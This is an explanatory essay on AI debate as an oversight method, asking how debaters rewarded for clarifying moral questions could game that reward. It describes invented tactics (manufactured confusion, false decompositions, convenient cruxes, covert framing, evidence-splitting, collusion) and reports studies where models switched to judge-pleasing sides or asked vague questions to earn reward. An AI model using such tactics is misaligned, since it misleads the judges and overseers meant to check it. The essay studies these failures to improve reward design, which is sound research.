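# How AI debaters can game rewards for clarification

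## Debaters paid to clarify rather than to win

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not easily answer alone. Two systems argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's decision serves as the reward for training them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and most experiments since have tried it on questions with a known correct answer. Moral questions have no answer key, so debaters might instead be given a clarification reward, which is a reward for something other than winning, such as telling the judge something that changes the judge's mind or finding the point on which a disagreement depends. But a debater may be able to collect this reward without making the question any clearer, or even while making it less clear.

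### How a debate becomes a reward

In the original game, both debaters see the question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Over many games, a training algorithm makes the models more likely to repeat whatever preceded a win, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves. After training, a user can skip the argument and take the answer that a debater opens with.

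Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply, without covering the beaches or the weather in February. It can be this short because each side has every reason to give the best reply available, so if Alice has no answer to Bob's point about the expedited service, there probably isn't one.

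The hope that honesty would win rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer has a flaw, and an equally able opponent gains by showing it to the judge, so a debater that expects such an opponent does better to start from the truth. In a small test, a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. However, the debaters could not misreport a pixel, and every image had a correct label to score against.

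The debate scheme rewards winning, even where its designers care about something else. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour whoever said "the most useful true thing", and they let both debaters argue for the same answer. Later experiments often assign each debater a side. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) remind debaters that winning is "the primary objective" and forbid them to concede.

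### Questions without an answer key

Suppose two debaters argue over whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare them distress. One says yes, because the patient has days left and the truth will frighten them and change nothing. The other says no, because the patient is entitled to know what is happening to them, and people who learn that doctors tell such lies will stop believing doctors. If the judge decides for the second debater, nobody can check whether the verdict is wrong, as they could with the handwritten digits, because there is no ground truth, meaning no independently known answer to compare it with. Moral truths may exist, but nobody can give the experimenter a list of them. An honest debater also can't count on exposing a flaw, since the opponent may have said nothing false. The opponent may only care more about distress than about candour, and a judge who weighs them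 the same way will agree.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that one can believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, and they ask whether argument would move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They also worry about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Kovařík and Carey (2019), who modelled debate mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the choice between two immigration policies as a case where a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer. Even their much simplified debates contain incentives to confuse the judge or to stall. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that failures on the human side may appear only once people discuss value-laden questions in ordinary language, so experiments on easier material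 may not reveal such problems.

Debate can help people judge claims even when they are controversial. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people's judgments were 10% more accurate overall after two AI advisers argued opposite sides than after a single adviser. But the experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could count the mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates without that help, on 145 questions drawn mostly from collections of moral dilemmas. The judge, a smaller language model instructed to be objective, picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever argued it. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. That is plausible, though their sources included some easy dilemmas, where one side might deserve to win every time. When the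 debaters could choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they frequently dropped the view they had expressed earlier and argued for the one the judge seemed likely to favour. Nobody had trained these ordinary chat models for debate, so a debate reward cannot have taught them this habit, but a reward for winning would presumably strengthen it.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the state of the field, concludes more generally that a method for getting truthful answers does not settle questions of value, because people value different things and what they think they want is often not what they would want on reflection. That more reflective self is not available to judge the debate.

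### Paying for something else

A debate about the dying patient could still be worth having. A debater might point out that "lie" could cover both telling the patient a falsehood and not mentioning the prognosis, and that both sides would let the doctor stay silent until the patient asks. The judge would then know where the two sides disagree, whichever side the judge favors. Or a debater might find a crux, a claim that would change someone's view on the main question if it were settled one way or the other. For this judge, it might be whether the patient once said that they would want to know. A clarification reward is attractive because debaters can make either contribution without anyone knowing the right moral answer.

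The published proposals take several approaches, and few were written with moral questions in mind. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace suggested paying an informant whenever the informant's evidence changes your mind. Grace thought the scheme would work even for "ought questions", and that the informant would not need to understand or share your values.

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* proposes a training procedure based on a similar idea. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, is rewarded for producing an argument that moves the person's view as far as possible from that prediction, in either direction. The predictor then revises its estimate, and the cycle repeats until the prediction settles. The predictor is the model kept after training, and in theory it has learned what the person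 would think after hearing every argument that could change their view. The procedure has no winning side and doesn't require known correct answers. Readers replying to the post worried that a view could stop changing without being correct. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) extends the market idea to groups of language models, which move a shared probability by adding evidence or steps of reasoning.

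Work on cruxes has not yet rewarded debaters for finding them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took hard exam questions on which two models disagreed and had the models look for the crux together, each free to adopt the other's answer. Weaker models, acting as judges, then reached the correct answer 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. The two models nearly always ended in agreement and the judge nearly always accepted their answer, so the result depends mostly on how good the pair is. It also depends on their honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume models that generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that a dishonest model would be as much of a problem here as in debate. They used only prompting and leave training to future work.

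*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scores cruxes, but to test models rather than to train them. A model poses a question whose answer should bear on a larger forecast, and the score depends on how far prediction-market prices move around the time the answer comes in. A question that cannot be resolved scores zero, because models could otherwise gain by being vague. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a related recommendation for training critics, the debaters who look for faults in an answer: reward falsifiable checks rather than disagreement itself. That is good advice for claims that can be checked, but in the case of the doctor's lie it covers little beyond factual questions, such as how often patients find out.

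*Empirical Progress on Debate* contains the proposal that deals most directly with values. An AI system would help a person work out what they want and how to say it, and the person would judge afterwards whether they understood themselves better. The speaker acknowledged, when answering questions, that someone could be manipulated into believing they did.

None of this work trained debaters on a clarification reward for moral questions, and no published study appears to have done so. The reward is so far only a design that could be built from existing parts. Any prediction of what debaters would learn from it is an inference from what it rewards, with some support from the behaviour of models that researchers have prompted or trained for other purposes.

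### How a reward comes apart from its aim

A reward is a measurement that stands in for something harder to measure. A school might pay its tutors according to how much a pupil's marks rise between a first test and a second. If the tutors don't know about the scheme, a bigger rise probably indicates better teaching. Once they know, they can earn as much by confusing the pupil before the first test as by teaching clearly before the second. Gaming a reward means raising the measurement without doing what its designers hoped to encourage.

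Debaters can learn to game a reward for clarification without intending to. If a school's tutors are all sincere but each year it keeps only those whose students improve most, tutors whose early lessons happen to confuse people will make up more and more of the staff. Reinforcement learning, which debate relies on, selects in much the same way because it strengthens whatever behavior came before a high reward, for good reasons or bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines misalignment broadly enough to include a bias that a model has learned as a sort of instinct, as well as deliberate deception.

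A debater can also earn a reward by honest mistake. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to predict the questions on which repeated forecasts of the same event would split, then compared these predictions with the questions on which the forecasts did split. The overlap was smaller than a random shuffle would have produced. A debater that names the wrong crux may therefore believe it is the right one, so far as a model believes anything, and a judge who finds the crux convincing will still reward the debater.

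*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the verdicts of the AI judge supplying the reward tracked correctness less well as training went on. Rewarding clarity could also favour positions that debaters do not hold. When Carro and colleagues had a model compare arguments from the same debater, it tended to rate those against the debater's prior view as clearer than those for it. Those arguments may well have been clearer, but a judge rewarding clarity would still have favoured them.

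Gaming was also an early objection to rewarding changed minds. Hubinger reports that Paul Christiano concluded Grace's scheme would fail because an informant who thinks ahead would split the evidence into ever smaller pieces to earn more. Suppose a debater is rewarded for how far the judge's belief moves, and has one argument that would take the judge from 50% to 70% in favour of the doctor's lie. By alternating points for and against, the debater could move the judge to 65%, back to 55% and then to 70%, and be rewarded for 40 percentage points of movement instead of 20. Hubinger's remedy is to train an adversary that pursues only the reward for its current step.

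Removing the competition between debaters can also remove a safeguard against collusion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided against it because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. A shared reward for clarity would allow the same collusion.

In a debate about whether to lie to a dying patient, there are at least four ways a debater could collect a clarification reward without clarifying anything. The examples here are invented, since nobody has yet trained a debater under the conditions that would produce them. A debater could manufacture confusion by insisting that nobody really knows what counts as a lie, letting the judge struggle for a while, and then supplying the ordinary definition. It could offer a false decomposition, telling the judge to weigh the distress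 the lie prevents against the chance that the patient finds out, a tidy split that omits whether the patient has a right to the truth. A debater defending the lie could choose a convenient crux, such as whether bad news causes distress, when the real dispute is over whether sparing someone distress can justify deceiving them. Or it could covertly steer the judge by summarizing the matter as a choice between comforting the patient and burdening them, which would shift the verdict while seeming neutral to the judge.

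## How a clarification can be scored

To reward a debater for clarifying a question, a training algorithm needs a numerical score for the clarification. The judge could rate how clear the debate made the question. The experimenter could instead measure how much surer the judge became, how much closer the judge came to a known correct answer, or how far the verdict would shift if a particular crux were settled. Only the score based on a correct answer distinguishes a judge who has learned something from one the debater has misled, and moral questions have no known correct answer.

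### Asking the judge

The simplest score is a rating. After a debate about lying to a dying patient, the judge marks from 1 to 10 how much clearer the question has become, and the debater earns that mark. Alternatively, the judge can read two contributions and pick the clearer one, which avoids the problem of judges giving most contributions similar marks. Both methods record the judge's impression, and people can feel clear about something they have misunderstood, so neither shows whether the judge could now explain the dispute or has reached a better verdict.

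De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small language model on a reward close to this one. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and judged them in pairs, and training then made it more likely to write the kind it had preferred. It judged arguments reasonably well. In pairs from a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it picked the one they preferred 78.5% of the time, excluding pairs where it called a tie or changed its choice when the order was reversed.

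Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous moral scenarios, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%, and the share of its everyday advice that was hedged or indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable, one of the few moral tasks with an answer key, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. These losses are small, and the reward was for good argument in general rather than clarity. Still, the model learned from ratings to sound surer about moral questions without getting better at them. The reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature.

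### Measuring how sure the judge is

The experimenter can avoid asking about clarity by asking the judge for a probability before and after the debate. Entropy converts that probability into a measure of uncertainty, in bits. If the judge gives one side of a yes-or-no question probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the judge's belief is 1 bit at 50% confidence, 0.469 bits at 90%, and zero at certainty. The debater's reward is the fall in entropy, often called the information gain.

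Suppose the debate about the dying patient comes to the factual question of whether most terminally ill patients at this hospital want to know their prognosis. A survey the judge hasn't seen shows that they do. The judge starts out 50% confident that they do, which is an entropy of 1 bit. An honest debater raises that confidence to 90%, where the entropy is 0.469 bits, and earns 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Another debater argues just as persuasively for the wrong answer and lowers the judge's confidence to 10%. The entropy at 10% is also 0.469 bits, so this debater earns 0.531 bits too.

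The entropy score also penalises debaters for raising good doubts. If the judge begins 90% sure of the wrong answer and a debater brings the judge back to 50%, the judge is better off but less certain, and the debater loses 0.531 bits. Roche and Shogenji discuss the same problem in the theory of information in *Information and Inaccuracy*. They argue that we can't both treat information as a reduction in uncertainty and hold that, other things being equal, more information leaves us better placed. They would measure information by the reduction in expected inaccuracy instead. Discouraging doubt seems especially unwise in a moral debate, where a confident judge may have overlooked something.

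One alternative is to reward any change of belief. Dai and colleagues do this in CruxBench with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new probability p′ lies from the old one:

KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

The score is never negative, so a debater who unsettles a confident judge earns something, whether or not the judge's confidence was misplaced.

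Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove that when measures of information and uncertainty are suitably matched, the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information. They also show that the valid measures of information are the only rewards that never give an informant a reason to delay, which matters for any scheme that rewards each turn. However, these averages cover every way the evidence might have turned out, while a debater chooses which evidence the judge sees. A debate can therefore depart from the averages in whichever direction increases the debater's reward.

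### Measuring progress towards the correct answer

When the experimenter knows the correct answer, the debater can earn the gain in its log-probability:

log₂(probability of the correct answer after the debate ÷ its probability before).

Moving the judge from 50% to 90% on the correct answer scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or +0.85 bits. Moving the judge from 50% to 10% scores log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The loss is larger because a logarithm drops steeply as the probability nears zero, so this measure heavily penalizes a debater for making the judge confident in a wrong answer. The table compares the three measures in bits.

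| Judge's probability for the correct answer | Fall in entropy | KL divergence | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | +0.53 | +0.53 | +0.85 |
| 50% to 10% | +0.53 | +0.53 | −2.32 |
| 90% to 50% | −0.53 | +0.74 | −0.85 |
| 10% to 50% | −0.53 | +0.74 | +2.32 |

The fall in entropy can still be a fair substitute for the gain in log-probability when the judge is well calibrated, meaning that the judge is right nine times out of ten when 90% sure. If debates take such a judge from 50% to 90% confidence, the average gain in log-probability is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which equals the fall in entropy. But suppose the debaters become so persuasive that the judge always ends up 90% sure and is right only half the time. The average gain in log-probability is then −0.74 bits, while the entropy score is still +0.53. The judge would have to be right about 73% of the time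 for the average gain to reach zero. A debater trained on the entropy score can therefore score higher by raising the judge's confidence without making the judge more accurate.

Something similar happens to models trained on their own confidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that confidence rewards can be used when no correct answer is available, but that optimising them can separate confidence from correctness and eventually make a model overconfident and worse at reasoning. The method helps only if the model's confidence is already correlated with correctness. This is only an analogy for debate, where the confidence is the judge's and the model being trained is the debater, but the debater has at least as much reason to separate confidence from correctness.

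The gain in log-probability is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't reflect how the judge reached the answer. A judge who trusted the more fluent debater may reach the right answer without understanding why it's right. For moral questions, the larger problem is that nobody can compute the gain, because that requires a known correct answer. An experimenter could enter their own moral opinion as the correct answer, but the debaters would then learn to argue for that opinion.

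### Scoring a crux

A debater can also earn a reward for pointing to a claim that nobody has settled yet. In the dying patient's case, the debater might point to the claim that the patient once asked to hear the truth. The judge is at 50% on whether the doctor may lie, and thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. The judge would drop to 10% if the claim were true and rise to 90% if it were false. The verdict would move 40 percentage points either way, so the expected shift is 40 points.

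Dai and colleagues define the value of a crux in terms of entropy instead. If q is the chance that the answer to the crux is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the verdicts that would follow a yes and a no, the value is

H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀).

For the patient's request this is 0.531 bits. They warn that different measures can rank the same questions differently. Suppose the judge's verdict starts at 50% and one debater nominates the question of whether the family agrees with the doctor, which would move it to 60% or 40% with equal chances. Another nominates the question of whether the patient signed a document forbidding such lies. The judge thinks this only 5% likely, but such a document would take the verdict to 0%, and its absence would raise the verdict to about 53%. The expected shift is 10 points for the family question and 5 for the document question. Measured by expected reduction in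 entropy, however, the document question scores higher, at 0.052 bits against 0.029. The choice of formula therefore determines which cruxes debaters will look for.

Both versions depend on hypothetical verdicts. In CruxBench, prediction markets supply real verdicts, but only for the answer that came in, so the benchmark has to average over many questions. Even after averaging, the cruxes chosen by the best of the eight models tested moved the market only slightly more than it moved at randomly chosen moments. In a moral debate, the judge would have to imagine both answers, and may be wrong about how they would react. Their numbers may also be inconsistent. A judge who is at 50% now, but says they would go to 20% if the claim were true and 30% if it were false, has reported an expected shift of at least 20 points when they should already have lowered their verdict. An experimenter could catch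 this, because the verdicts for yes and no, weighted by how likely each answer is, should average out to the present one.

The score also doesn't measure whether a claim should affect the judge's verdict, or whether the debater passed over a more important one. Reber and colleagues define a crux for forecasters as a factual question on which disagreement would lead to different probabilities. Limiting cruxes in debate to factual questions would exclude moral ones, such as whether sparing someone distress can justify deceiving them. If debaters may nominate moral claims, only the hypothetical verdicts can be scored, because nobody can settle the claims themselves.

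### Rewards for clarifying questions

In 2026 several groups trained models to ask a user to clarify a request before acting on it, a task related to clarifying debates. Most rewarded some form of information gain, and nearly all relied on knowing what the user wanted or what the right answer was.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to question customers for a customer-service agent. The reward was the increase in the log-probability of the customer's true goal after the customer replied. The agent's success rate rose modestly, from 16.5% without clarification to 18.3% on retail tasks, and from 14.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks. When the reward was instead a language model's rating of the questions' quality, the agent did equally well on retail tasks but completed only 8% of airline tasks, a domain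 absent from the training. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that rewarding questions for seeming good can produce questions that are good only in domains like those seen in training.

During training, another model played the customer. If this customer revealed the goal in reply to any question at all, the questioner could earn the reward without learning to ask anything useful. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict customer who gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. A debate judge who becomes more certain after any confident statement would similarly let a debater earn the reward without clarifying anything. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their reward needs the true goal, which real users may never state clearly.

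Another system, CIGAsk, answers questions that leave something out. When a user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table covering two years, an untrained model replied "Could you provide more context?", learned nothing new and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got it right. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, rewarded each question according to how much the reply raised the log-probability of the correct answer. They added a bonus for asking when a label marked the query as ambiguous, and a penalty for asking when it was clear. The trained system reached 0.795 on a standard measure of answer accuracy when a frozen copy of the model scored its questions, but only 0.607 when the model in training scored its own. This result comes from a single training run, but it is a reason not to use the same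 model, still in training, as both debater and judge.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to facts that the agent could look up. The reward is based on the user's true goal when the agent questions the user, and on the next action in a reference solution when it consults a database. A question that makes the correct goal or action seem less likely earns a negative reward, as a misleading argument would if moral debates had known correct answers.

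In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) selected clarifying questions without using a correct answer. They gave the same request to five language models, grouped the replies by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. They then tried several clarifying questions, with a model playing the user, and kept the one after which the five models agreed most. This is the entropy score with a panel in place of a judge. A model trained on questions chosen this way asked about the right missing detail 55% of the time on one test, compared with 43% for a model trained without that selection. But Yang and colleagues used the score to prepare training examples, so the trained model had no chance to adapt its questions to the panel. The five models also sometimes agreed even when a request lacked essential information, so Yang and colleagues had other models judge those cases.

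### InfoPO and the vague question

Of these methods, InfoPO is the closest to a reward that a moral debate could use, because it measures information gain without an answer key. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a user's reply changes what the model does next. After the model asks a question, receives a reply and acts, the training program calculates how probable that action was given the reply. It then replaces the reply with "No information found" and calculates the probability again. The reward for the question is the difference in log-probability, averaged over the tokens (roughly, the words) of the action. If the user gives an order number and the model looks up that order, the lookup would have been very unlikely without the reply, so the question receives a large reward.

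A model could game this by asking "Could you tell me more?" again and again, since a long, rambling reply may change its next action without supplying what the task requires. InfoPO has two defences. The model also earns a reward for completing the task, and a "variance gate" determines how much the information gain counts beside it. The model attempts each task several times. If all the attempts do equally well or equally badly, the task reward gives the algorithm nothing to prefer, so the gate lets the information gain guide the learning. Once some attempts do better than others, the gate closes and the task reward takes over. The weight is

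g = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T)),

where s is the standard deviation of the task rewards across the attempts and T is a constant. With no spread, g is 0.5, its maximum. At the setting used for customer-service tasks, a spread of 0.5 brings it below 0.0001.

To check for vague questions, Kong and colleagues compared generic questions with targeted ones, which ask for a specific detail the task needs, such as a customer's order number. They also trained a version without the gate, in which the information gain kept a fixed weight.

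| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by information gain | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Correlation of information gain with response length | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, most of the best-rewarded turns asked targeted questions, and long responses had little advantage. Without it, generic questions became much more common and received higher rewards on average than targeted ones. The trained models gamed the clarification reward in this way while the task reward was still in place.

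A moral debate has no task to complete. If debaters were trained by this method, every attempt would receive the same task reward of zero, so s would always be zero and the gate would stay fully open. Kong and colleagues also tried training on the information gain alone. The larger of their two models then averaged 0.312 across the benchmarks, compared with 0.455 under the full method. The smaller averaged 0.319, slightly below its 0.326 before training. They did not report how often these versions asked vague questions, and moral debate differs a lot from customer service. But the protection that worked in their experiments came from the task reward, which a moral debate doesn't have.

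### Testing what the judge has understood

A fifth option is to test the judge before and after the debate, by having them paraphrase each side's position or answer questions about the dispute. For example, does the debater who opposes the lie think the doctor must volunteer the prognosis? Would the other debater still defend the lie if the patient had asked directly? These questions have correct answers even if the moral question doesn't, because they are about the debaters' positions. The experimenter can go back to rewarding the gain in the log-probability the judge gives to the correct answer. This lowers the debater's reward if the judge confidently misunderstands the dispute, but not if the judge understands it better and becomes less sure of the verdict.

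So far, we can only infer the weaknesses of such a test. If the debaters can predict the questions, they will teach the answers and neglect the rest of the dispute, and if they write the questions themselves, they will choose easy ones. When the judge restates a debater's position, that debater knows best whether the restatement is accurate, but has a motive to reject it if an opponent would earn the reward. Debaters might also simplify their positions until anyone could repeat them. If the judge is a language model, it could do well by copying from the transcript, so the test would have to use cases the debate had not covered.

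Even a well-made test would cover only part of what a clarification reward is for. For instance, after a false decomposition, the judge may answer every question about the parts correctly without noticing what the debater left out. A judge could also describe both positions fairly and still lean towards one because of how a debater introduced them.

Some of that leaning might show up in a different test, which presents the same conflict from each party's point of view and checks whether the judge sides with the narrator each time. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a benchmark that includes such a test, and their model sided with the narrator from both perspectives in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. The test requires no moral answer key, since a judge that sides with both narrators must be wrong at least once. But a judge could pass it by siding with the same party both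 times for a bad reason.

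## Feeling that a matter is clear and understanding it

A judge who rates how clear a debate has made a question is reporting a feeling, which can arise without understanding. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), argues that this leaves people open to manipulation, because they use the feeling to decide when they have thought enough.

### An argument in four premises

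By "clarity" Nguyen means only the feeling that goes with understanding, whether or not the person understands anything. The argument rests on four premises:

1. People have limited time and attention, so they need some signal that they have thought about a matter enough.
2. The feeling of clarity often serves as that signal, and confusion as the signal to keep going.
3. The feeling can arise without understanding.
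4. Someone who doesn't have to be accurate can produce the feeling more easily than someone who does.

If all four are true, a manipulator can make a false account feel clear, and people will stop examining it before they find its flaws. The account only has to be convincing on the surface. Nguyen compares it to a Potemkin village, where facades are enough as long as nobody tries to go inside. The trick works even better if the manipulator makes something else seem confusing, because people will then spend their attention on that. A debater defending the lie to the dying patient might present a neat case for it and suggest that "consent" is a hopelessly confusing idea. The judge might then spend the rest of the debate on consent.

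As with other kinds of gaming, nobody has to plan this. Nguyen's later paper *Hostile Epistemology* describes a food company that tries one recipe after another and keeps whatever sells. The company ends up exploiting people's appetite for salt and sugar without meaning to.

### Imitating understanding

On Nguyen's account, understanding something means grasping how its parts fit together, not only knowing many separate facts about it. Coming to understand brings a pleasant moment when a person suddenly sees where a stray piece of information fits. Afterwards the person can categorise new cases more easily, explain them, and communicate the explanation to others. A manipulator can imitate each of these abilities.

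Categorising feels easy when there are few categories and everything fits into one of them. Nguyen's example is the worldview of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, as two researchers who studied his programme described it. It divides everyone into those on the side of right and those working to undermine it. A listener can place any politician or newspaper at once because this scheme ignores most of the differences between people.

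A conspiracy theory can seem to explain things without doing so. It is hard to explain why sincere people disagree about morals, but much easier if you assume that one side is in league with a secret elite. The theory can also explain why people criticize it. If Limbaugh predicts that the press will accuse him of lying, any such accusation confirms his prediction. Nguyen adds that explaining the accusation away so easily is pleasant and feels like understanding, so contrary evidence can make the theory seem clearer.

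Nguyen's example for communication is a university where he once worked, which filed students' test scores under official learning outcomes, such as critical thinking. These outcomes supported the department's outcomes, which supported the university's "core values". A teacher who used the official terms could justify a course quickly, and everyone knew what to do with the figures. The teacher seemed clear because the university had built its system around those terms, and would have seemed just as clear if the scores had shown little about the students' education.

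A debater could describe a dispute over a dying patient as kindness against rule-following. The judge could then sort every argument under one heading or the other, explain the opponent's objections as a love of rules, and sum up the dispute in a sentence. Believers in a conspiracy theory also produce explanations faster than other people, but their explanations don't depend on what happened. Because these abilities are real, false clarity is difficult to detect by asking people to show what they can do with an idea.

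### How well the premises hold

People clearly need a signal to stop investigating, because nobody can check everything. Nguyen admits to not having checked, in a single week, the children's new vitamins or the background of a doctor at a walk-in clinic. A debate's fixed number of turns partly provides this signal for a judge, but the judge still has to decide during the debate which claims to examine and which to treat as settled.

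The evidence that clarity is the signal is weaker. Nguyen calls this premise a supposition and says it needs more empirical study. The best evidence concerns fluency, which is how easily people process information. People are more likely to accept an idea that is familiar, or a statement in a legible typeface. This shows that ease helps people believe something, but not that it makes them stop investigating. Nguyen allows that fluency alone may seem too slight to end an important inquiry. The other evidence is that people adopt conspiracy theories and crude performance measures without checking them enough. The premise would explain this, but so would trust in the source or the wish to belong to a group. Nguyen later concedes that clarity may not be exactly the right signal, but argues that others can exploit any signal people use to decide when to stop investigating.

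This weakness matters less than it might seem for a clarification reward. If the score is the judge's own rating, the debater earns it by making the judge feel that the matter is clear, whether or not the judge then stops thinking. Stopping matters mainly because a judge who stops is less likely to notice what the debater did. The argument also applies to an AI judge without feelings, as long as something other than understanding can raise its rating.

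People can feel that they understand something without understanding it, and this is the premise with the most evidence behind it. J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, traces much of the feeling to two familiar biases, one of which is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. People remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been, and after three to six months 84% of them showed the bias. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review of this research, suggests one reason is that people can mistake the ease of understanding an outcome for a sign that it was likely all along. They also tend to settle on a single causal story and neglect other reasonable ones.

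The other bias is overconfidence. When people in one experiment gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more frequent cause of death, they were right only 73% of the time. Trout equates this confidence with the conviction that a good explanation produces. This is questionable, because being sure of a fact is not quite the same as feeling that an explanation fits together. But the history of science has more direct cases, such as Ptolemy, who thought it pointless to look for the causes of falling once it was clear to him that the earth stood at the centre of the universe.

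A feeling of clarity can be worth trusting even if it is sometimes wrong. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that fluency is a good guide to truth as long as people meet more true statements than false ones. In an invented example, a judge hears 70 sound explanations and 30 hollow ones. If 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the hollow ones seem clear, the judge finds 65 explanations clear, of which 56, or 86%, are sound. Now suppose that training on the judge's ratings leaves 30 sound explanations and 70 hollow ones, and that the hollow ones now seem clear 90% of the time. The judge then finds 24 sound explanations and 63 hollow ones clear, so the feeling is right only 28% of the time. Training could therefore make it a bad mistake to trust a feeling that the judge had good reason to trust before.

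The remaining advantage is not having to be accurate. A debater that may say anything can also give any honest account, so the clearest account available to it is at least as clear as the clearest honest one. This freedom helps most when an honest account has to include exceptions or admit that the question is still open, as an honest account of a moral question often must. It may not help at all when the truth is simple. But a false account may need revising when the judge raises a new case, while an accurate one still holds. Nguyen answers that the false account only has to last until the judge stops asking questions.

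Nguyen proposes becoming suspicious of ideas that seem too clear, as many people have learned to be suspicious of food that tastes too good. This may help a person reading the news, but it would make a poor scoring rule. Some explanations are clear because they are right, and a judge who marked them down would be rewarding confused ones. Debaters could also adapt to the rule. When buying alcohol, Nguyen assumes that the better the label looks, the worse the drink will be, and expects that producers may already be responding with deliberately plain labels. A judge who distrusted smooth arguments would likewise teach debaters to make theirs slightly less polished.

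### Doing without the feeling

Trout would stop using the feeling as a guide, and prefers to judge a way of explaining things by whether it tends to produce increasingly accurate theories. Nguyen presents this as a proposal to judge explanations by prediction and testing, but in the 2002 paper Trout calls prediction "over-rated", because people can know what contributed to an event without being able to predict the next one. For example, investigators may find that tiredness, bad weather and a misheard message contributed to a plane crash, but crews are often tired and the weather is often bad, and most of those flights land safely.

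Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, review studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas based on the same evidence. The formulas nearly always did at least as well, on questions from academic performance to criminal reoffending. Unstructured interviews made the experts' predictions worse. Interviewers come away feeling that they understand the candidate, and only the candidate's later record can show that they were wrong.

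Philosophers disagree about how much Trout meant to reject. De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, reads Trout as rejecting understanding itself, and defends a pragmatic kind of understanding that matters for knowledge. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* replies that this is a fundamental misreading. Trout's 2002 paper supports the reply, since it says that understanding must consist in something other than the feeling of understanding. If part of understanding is skill in using an idea, as de Regt holds, the two positions may not differ much, because one can test a skill without asking how it feels.

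Nguyen objects that Trout's advice suits scientific communities, which have generations to test a theory, better than a person who has to decide something today. In ethics, no result arrives even after generations. Bridges fall down if engineers have a bad theory of them, but nothing so obvious happens to people whose moral reasoning has gone wrong. Nguyen suggests that this makes questions of value a good target for a manipulator. Several other tests could take the place of prediction in ethics.

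One option is to use prediction only for the factual parts of a moral question, though people who agreed on every fact about the dying patient could still disagree about the lie.

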